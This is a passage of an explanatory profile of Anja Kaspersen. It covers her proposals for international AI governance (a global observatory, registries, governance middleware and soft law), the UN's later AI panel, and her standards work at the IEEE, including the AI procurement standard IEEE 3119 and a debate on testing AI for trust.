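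They thought two things stood in the way. One was "social silences", a term from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu and the journalist Gillian Tett for subjects people avoid discussing, such as job losses. The other was the "governance invisibility cloak", a guideline that appears to deal with a problem but in practice helps a company hide it.

Kaspersen and Wallach's economic history is too simple. In Britain, wages lagged behind productivity for decades during the first Industrial Revolution, and workers gained a larger share only later, after long political struggles. Owners today don't keep all the gains either, since some reach customers as lower prices. Kaspersen and Wallach offered no figures, but their worry about the balance of power between owners and workers does not depend on owners taking everything.

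They also wrote that a large language model can return only what people have put into it. That claim has not held up well. In September 2025, as Kahn mentions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached gold-medal level at an international programming contest, where the problems are new each year.

In one published reply, Kate Jones of the London institute Chatham House argued that human rights should be at the centre of AI governance, according to the Council's *Framing ethical perspectives*. Kaspersen and Wallach had mentioned rights and dignity but called ethics the language for the reset. Rights have a practical advantage because many states have already accepted legal duties to protect them.

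### A framework for international governance

The reset article had many questions and few institutions. In June 2023 AIEI and the standards arm of the IEEE, the engineering body where Kaspersen now works, held expert workshops at UNESCO in Paris and the ITU in Geneva. The participants included Marcus and Bogdan-Martin. On 5 July the Council published the result, *A Framework for the International Governance of AI* (2023), with a note that taking part did not mean endorsing it. It has five components:

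| Component | Task | Powers |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral technical organisation | Find out which laws, standards and practices have the widest acceptance | Assesses and reports only |
| Global AI Observatory | Collect standardised reports on AI systems, keep registries, bring experts together and publish an annual report | No stated power to compel anyone |
| "Normative governance capability" | Promote compliance with global standards, probably within the UN | "Limited enforcement powers", left undefined |
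| Certification toolbox | Check that systems and processes meet standards | Assessors independent of the developers can certify |
| Technical tools | Provide free software or hardware for audits and safety checks | Help others to enforce rules |

The observatory would keep four registries. One would record harmful incidents. Another would list new and expected uses of AI so that regulators could prepare for them. A third would hold each system's history, including its tests, its updates and the experience of countries that had used it. This would help governments that cannot afford to test a system themselves. The fourth would record where data, code and models came from.

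Companies could offer technical advice and help build the tools, but they would have no final say over the rules, their enforcement or who received the tools. Kaspersen's 2016 platform had also been open to companies, but without such limits. By 2023 she and her colleagues were openly worried about regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulators.

Geoff Mulgan of University College London and several colleagues drew up the detailed plan for the observatory. They modelled it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate science for governments without telling them what to do, but they wanted the observatory to work much faster. The idea also resembles a committee for coordinating technology governance that Wallach and Gary Marchant proposed in 2015.

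### Governance "middleware"

On 29 September 2023 Kaspersen and Wallach sent a set of these papers to the UN Secretary-General's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, as *Envisioning Modalities for AI Governance* (2023). Gill had been a guest on their podcast that February. The set contained the framework, the observatory plan, a summary of a paper on soft law and a new article by Kaspersen alone. The Council published her article separately on 4 October as *"Middleware" and Modalities for the International Governance of AI* (2023).

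In computing, middleware is software that connects programs or devices that weren't designed to work together. Kaspersen used the word for bodies and procedures that would connect existing laws, standards and voluntary schemes in different countries. She feared that without these connections, companies would move to wherever the rules were loosest. Her final goal was binding global regulation, ideally with a treaty, but she thought governments could start on middleware in the meantime, through existing organisations or new ones.

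She listed 17 possibilities, in no order of importance. One was the "technology passport", which the framework had mentioned only briefly. Suppose a hospital buys an AI system that reads X-rays. Independent experts check the system against agreed criteria and add a "stamp" to its passport. If the developer later trains it on new data, or the hospital wants to use it for a different disease, the experts review it again. A regulator in another country could then look through the stamps instead of starting from nothing.

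Several other ideas came from arms control. States and companies would declare their AI work through a "declaration portal", much as some treaties require states to declare their weapons or laboratories. An assembly modelled on the meetings of treaty members could agree to restrict dangerous uses before a treaty existed. Teams of outside experts would examine AI systems, and a council of technology firms would meet every quarter.

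Kaspersen warned against plans that are too ambitious to succeed, but her own list of 17 activities is ambitious, and she did not say which should come first. In 2004 she had complained that the UN responded to every coordination problem by creating another coordinating body. This time she allowed existing organisations to share the work, which reduces the risk of adding another such body. She also admitted she had no answer to some basic questions, including who would settle disputes and how the middleware bodies would stay independent.

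### Enforcement and rivalry

Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen argued in *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions* that only the body with enforcement powers would need a treaty, and that the rest should not have to wait for one. The rest would rely on soft law, which is much the same as the soft governance of Kaspersen's 2016 articles. Soft law can have real consequences even though it is not legally binding. If an insurer sets safety conditions, for example, a company that ignores them may be unable to sell its product. Soft law can also lead to treaties. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was not binding when states adopted it in 1948, but it later became the basis for treaties that are.

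This deals better with delay than with refusal to cooperate. A company that gains from secrecy has little reason to fill in the observatory's registries, and a government building military AI has even less. Nobody could easily check what a state said about its software in a declaration portal, a problem Boulanin had raised about Kaspersen's nuclear proposals in 2019. Wallach and colleagues suggested protected channels for whistleblowers and monitoring of the computing power that AI systems use. Both would help, but monitoring also needs the cooperation of states and companies.

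In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed an international organisation that would certify countries according to how well they regulate AI. Other states could refuse to import products that rely on AI from an uncertified country, and could stop selling it specialised AI chips. This gives governments a reason to comply, which the Carnegie framework mostly lacks. Reuel worked on both proposals, and the soft-law paper cites the certification plan as a way to harmonise standards. However, the trade threat works only if the largest economies join, and they are the most likely to quarrel.

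Kaspersen, Mulgan and their colleagues acknowledged that rivalry, pointing out that China wanted to ban AI output that undermined state power, while the United States was likely to want maximum freedom. They thought both countries could still use the same facts, since no country benefits from AI that is out of control. But leaders can agree on the facts and still race if each thinks the other will not stop.

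In *The AI power paradox* (2023), Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman treated the arms race as a separate problem. They proposed separate arrangements for it, alongside one body to establish facts and another to handle disruption. They also feared that AI was moving too fast for governments to write useful rules in time. The registries would give governments some warning but would not speed up legislation.

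Other writers doubted that states would accept a single structure. Klein and Patrick (2024), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, expected many overlapping institutions, shaped by the interests of powerful states and companies. *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* advises the UN against creating a broad AI agency when states agree on so little, and suggests that it concentrate on standards and ethics. These objections don't rule out most of Kaspersen's middleware, because its purpose is to connect separate institutions, but they apply much more strongly to the proposed UN enforcement body.

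### What the UN has created since

In September 2024, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, which started work on a scientific panel on AI, according to Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy*. The General Assembly set up the 40-member panel in August 2025, along with an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments and others.

Like the proposed observatory, the panel publishes an annual report on the evidence and leaves policy to governments. But it covers only non-military AI, and its mandate does not include the observatory's four registries. Kaspersen had imagined that her assembly would have the power to restrict a technology, but the dialogue is only a place to talk and, like the panel, cannot enforce anything.

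Besides the submission to Gill, Kaspersen and Wallach or their colleagues presented the framework to a group of UN agencies and at an ITU summit in July 2023. There is no evidence that the framework influenced the panel's design, and many people were proposing an IPCC for AI that year, including Bremmer and Suleyman.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation based in Strasbourg, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024, less than a year after Wallach and colleagues predicted a "slow and laborious" path to effective enforcement. The treaty leaves each state considerable freedom over how to deal with private companies, so enforcement has lagged behind it.

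## What is her work at the IEEE, and what else does she do now?

Kaspersen is now a director at the IEEE, the world's largest professional body for engineers and other technical specialists, and at its standards association, IEEE SA. Her World Economic Forum biography gives her full title as "Director for Global Markets Development, Frontier Issues and Critical Technologies". A technical standard is an agreed document on how to design, test or describe a product or process. Following it is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it. The IEEE's best-known standards are probably the ones behind Wi-Fi.

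Her title varies between sources. The heading of the same Forum biography gives it as "AI, Frontier and Critical Technologies", and the moderator of a 2025 panel introduced her as director for "New Frontiers, and Emerging Spaces". Some biographies are out of date. The Kofi Annan Foundation's *Anja Kasperssen*, which misspells her surname, still lists her as a Carnegie senior fellow and co-chair of AIEI, which ended in 2024.

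Her job title suggests she deals with governments, companies and international organisations more than with the text of standards, which IEEE volunteers write. The AI Speakers Agency's promotional profile credits her with leading major initiatives on autonomous systems and "ethically aligned design", the IEEE's name for considering ethics from the start of a project. It also says she advises on safety and supports policy work on generative AI and defence.

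### From committees to a staff post

Kaspersen was active in the IEEE before she worked there. By 2021 she belonged to its Council on Extended Intelligence and co-chaired IEEE "industry initiatives", according to her biography for the Stavros Niarchos Foundation conference. IEEE SA and the MIT Media Lab had launched the Council in 2018 to promote AI that adds to people's abilities instead of replacing them.

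She also co-founded an IEEE programme on AI and the life sciences, a topic close to her UN work on biological weapons. The programme is part of Industry Connections, through which people explore a new subject together, often before anyone is ready to write a standard for it.

The date she joined the IEEE staff is uncertain. The 2021 biography mentions no staff post, but she had one by July 2025. She had probably started before AIEI closed, because the Kofi Annan Foundation lists her IEEE job alongside her Carnegie fellowship. The date matters a little because the Carnegie framework grew out of workshops with IEEE SA and gave a large role to standards and certification, both of which the IEEE works on.

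### How the IEEE makes a standard

A standard starts with a group of people or companies who think one is needed. They submit a project authorization request, which sets out what the standard would cover and why. If the IEEE SA Standards Board approves the request, a working group forms and starts drafting, often from documents its members already have (IEEE SA, *Standards Development*, 2026).

The group normally has four years but can ask for more. Its meetings are open to anyone interested, and participants must disclose their employers and other affiliations. According to IEEE SA (2022), drafting takes six months to more than three years, and the ballot takes another six months to more than a year.

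Voters in the ballot need not have helped draft the standard. According to IEEE (2023), at least 75 per cent of the votes must be in favour, and the drafters must consider every negative vote that comes with comments, even after the draft has reached 75 per cent. The draft then goes to a review committee and back to the Standards Board for final approval. An approved standard stays active for ten years, and the IEEE can revise it during that time.

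This must have been a change from the Conference on Disarmament, where Kaspersen had watched single governments stop everyone else. At the IEEE, one objector can demand an answer but cannot block the result. Members can more easily accept being outvoted there, partly because nobody has to use the standard.

The process gives companies more power than the Carnegie framework would have, because their employees can write a standard and vote on it. IEEE SA tells its committees to watch for and report any company or interest group that dominates the work. This protects better against one firm taking over than against an industry whose firms all want the same weak rule.

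### How a voluntary standard gains force

In May 2025 the IEEE published IEEE 3119, a standard for buying AI. IEEE SA's *Process Model and Requirements Aimed at AI Procurement* argues that governments' usual purchasing methods no longer work for systems that can affect people's rights, safety and access to services. The standard guides buyers through defining the problem, preparing the tender, comparing suppliers, negotiating the contract and monitoring the supplier afterwards.

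A city might want software to help decide who gets housing support. Officials following the standard would first have to establish what was wrong with the existing process, and they might find that they needed more staff instead. If they still wanted the software, they could require the supplier to test it for bias, share the results and let outsiders check them. The standard is voluntary for the city, but once those conditions are in a signed contract, the supplier is legally bound by them.

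The standard responds to a complaint Kaspersen and Wallach made in 2021, that officials were buying systems they did not understand. But nothing connects Kaspersen with the drafting. Gisele Waters chaired the work, and NASPO Pulse's *AI for Government*, a podcast for American state purchasing officials, names Waters and Cari Miller as leaders behind the standard. Waters and Miller also founded the AI Procurement Lab.

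A contract works only if the buyer can insist on its terms. A national health service probably can, but a small town buying an off-the-shelf product from a very large company may have to accept the terms it is offered. The standard is 177 pages long, and one online seller charges $172 for it.

Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that follows a "harmonised standard" gets a presumption of conformity, so authorities assume its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence otherwise. The company can prove compliance in other ways, but following the standard is usually easier. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards, and the European Commission checks them against the Act before they take legal effect.

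IEEE 3119 does not have that status. IEEE SA's *Why Guidelines and Regulatory Compliance are Needed in AI Procurement* describes the standard as aligned with the AI Act. That alignment may help a buyer, but it does not give a supplier a presumption of conformity.

### Turning values into tests

Kaspersen set out her own view of standards on 10 July 2025, at a Geneva summit run by the ITU, the UN's telecoms agency. She was on a panel about whether anyone can test AI for trust, moderated by Robert Trager, who in 2023 had proposed certifying countries. Digital Watch's *Can we test for trust?* (2025) has a transcript.

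She began by questioning the title. Trust, she said, "is not a property of machines" but the way institutions and societies deal with uncertainty. She complained that people use words like "trust" and "responsibility" as slogans, which hide largely unrelated problems. For example, a system can keep working under stress and still be unfair, or protect privacy without letting anyone trace where its data came from. Each of these problems needs its own tests and its own responsible people.

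The IEEE therefore tries to split large ethical concerns into narrow properties that people can check. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) quotes her as saying that ethics become operational "by translating values like fairness or accountability into explicit, verifiable properties". The quotation leaves out an important point she went on to make on the panel, that this makes ethical commitments "contestable as well as enforceable". A company's promise to be fair tells people little, but if the company has to say how it measures fairness, others can check the figures and also object to the measure.

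They may well object, because reasonable measures of fairness can conflict. Suppose a bank's software assesses 100 loan applicants in each of two towns. In the richer town 80 of them would repay, and in the poorer town 40 would. In both towns the software approves 80 per cent of the people who would repay and 20 per cent of those who would not. That seems fair, since it treats each group the same way in both towns.

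But of the 68 people it approves in the richer town, 64 repay, or 94 per cent. In the poorer town it approves 44 and 32 repay, or 73 per cent. Anyone who thinks an approval should be equally reliable in both towns will call the software biased. The bank cannot satisfy both definitions as long as it approves some people who will not repay, because the towns start with different repayment rates. No test can settle which definition is right, so somebody has to choose, and the choice is political even if an engineering committee makes it.

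Kaspersen's point about contestability is a partial answer, because a written definition makes the choice visible, but how much that helps depends on who can contest it. Another panellist, Rachel Adams of the Global Center on AI Governance, pointed out that standard-setting had long underrepresented developing countries, and that the people who build AI models often also design the tests for them. The IEEE's open meetings remove one barrier, but people still need the expertise and time to take part for several years.

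The loan software is also an easy case because its yes-or-no decisions can be counted. A chatbot gives long answers to millions of different questions, and it is much harder to say what would make them fair as a whole. In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi (2025) used fairness and bias in large language models as their test case and found it unclear what should be standardised for advanced AI, when, and by whom. Kaspersen recognised part of the problem, saying that generative models often influence how people frame a decision.

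Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, had a more basic objection. He told the panel that societies disagree on values, that values change over time, and that nobody knows how to program even fixed values into AI. He also argued that testers can look only for dangers they have thought of, which is a serious limitation if a system is cleverer than they are. This is a strong argument against treating a passed test as proof of safety, but a weaker one against testing at all, because a hospital can still learn something useful by checking whether its software misses more tumours in women than in men.

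Drawing on her experience in arms control, Kaspersen said that "formal compliance is never enough", because a system can pass its technical checks and then fail under the combined stresses of real use. She wanted verification to continue for as long as the technology kept changing. That is difficult with a standard, which may take four years to write and can stay active for ten. This slow schedule suits a standard like IEEE 3119, which sets out steps for buying software carefully, better than one that sets exact test scores, because those steps should change more slowly than the software.

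Some values may be impossible to test. Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, criticise approaches, including the EU's, that treat trust as something engineers can design and evaluate. They see trust as a relationship that people build and experience differently across cultures. Kaspersen agrees that trust is not a feature of the machine, but she sets the word aside and looks for narrower things to measure, while they want developers to work on the relationship itself. An auditor can more easily check whether someone refused housing support has a right of appeal, and how long appeals take, than whether they felt listened to.

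In her closing remarks, Kaspersen asked policymakers and engineers to work out together what they mean by their terms. "Safety", for instance, may mean reliability to an engineer and human rights to an official. She also recalled the head of OpenAI predicting at the previous year's summit that governance would "asymptote off", which she took to mean that it would fall behind the technology. To prevent that, she wanted governments to consult technical bodies before companies release their systems. She described most such bodies as independent and neutral. The IEEE may be neutral as an organisation, but many people in its working groups have employers with a stake in the outcome, so it makes them disclose who they work for.

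### Other current roles

In 2025 Kaspersen joined a UN working group on data governance, under the Commission on Science and Technology for Development. UN member states asked for the group in the Global Digital Compact. Its job is to recommend how countries can share data safely and spread the benefits more fairly, and its members come from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Her 2016 article for the Red Cross, on refugees' data, covered a related subject.

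She also sits on INTERPOL's ethics committee in a personal capacity. She is an executive in residence at New York University, a role for experienced practitioners that is usually separate from the permanent faculty. The Kofi Annan Foundation, which the former UN Secretary-General set up, lists her as a special advisor on digital technologies, equity, peace and democracy.

The Forum's biography also links her to Force for Good, an initiative that encourages large financial institutions to invest in sustainable development. One paragraph places her on its advisory council and another on its board, so her exact position is unclear. The biography also lists her on the council of the International Military Council on Climate and Security, a network of senior military and security figures concerned with the effects of climate change.

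Kaspersen was on the "100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics" list in 2019 and 2020, the World Summit AI community's list of 50 top innovators in 2020, and a list of Norway's 50 leading women in technology in 2024.
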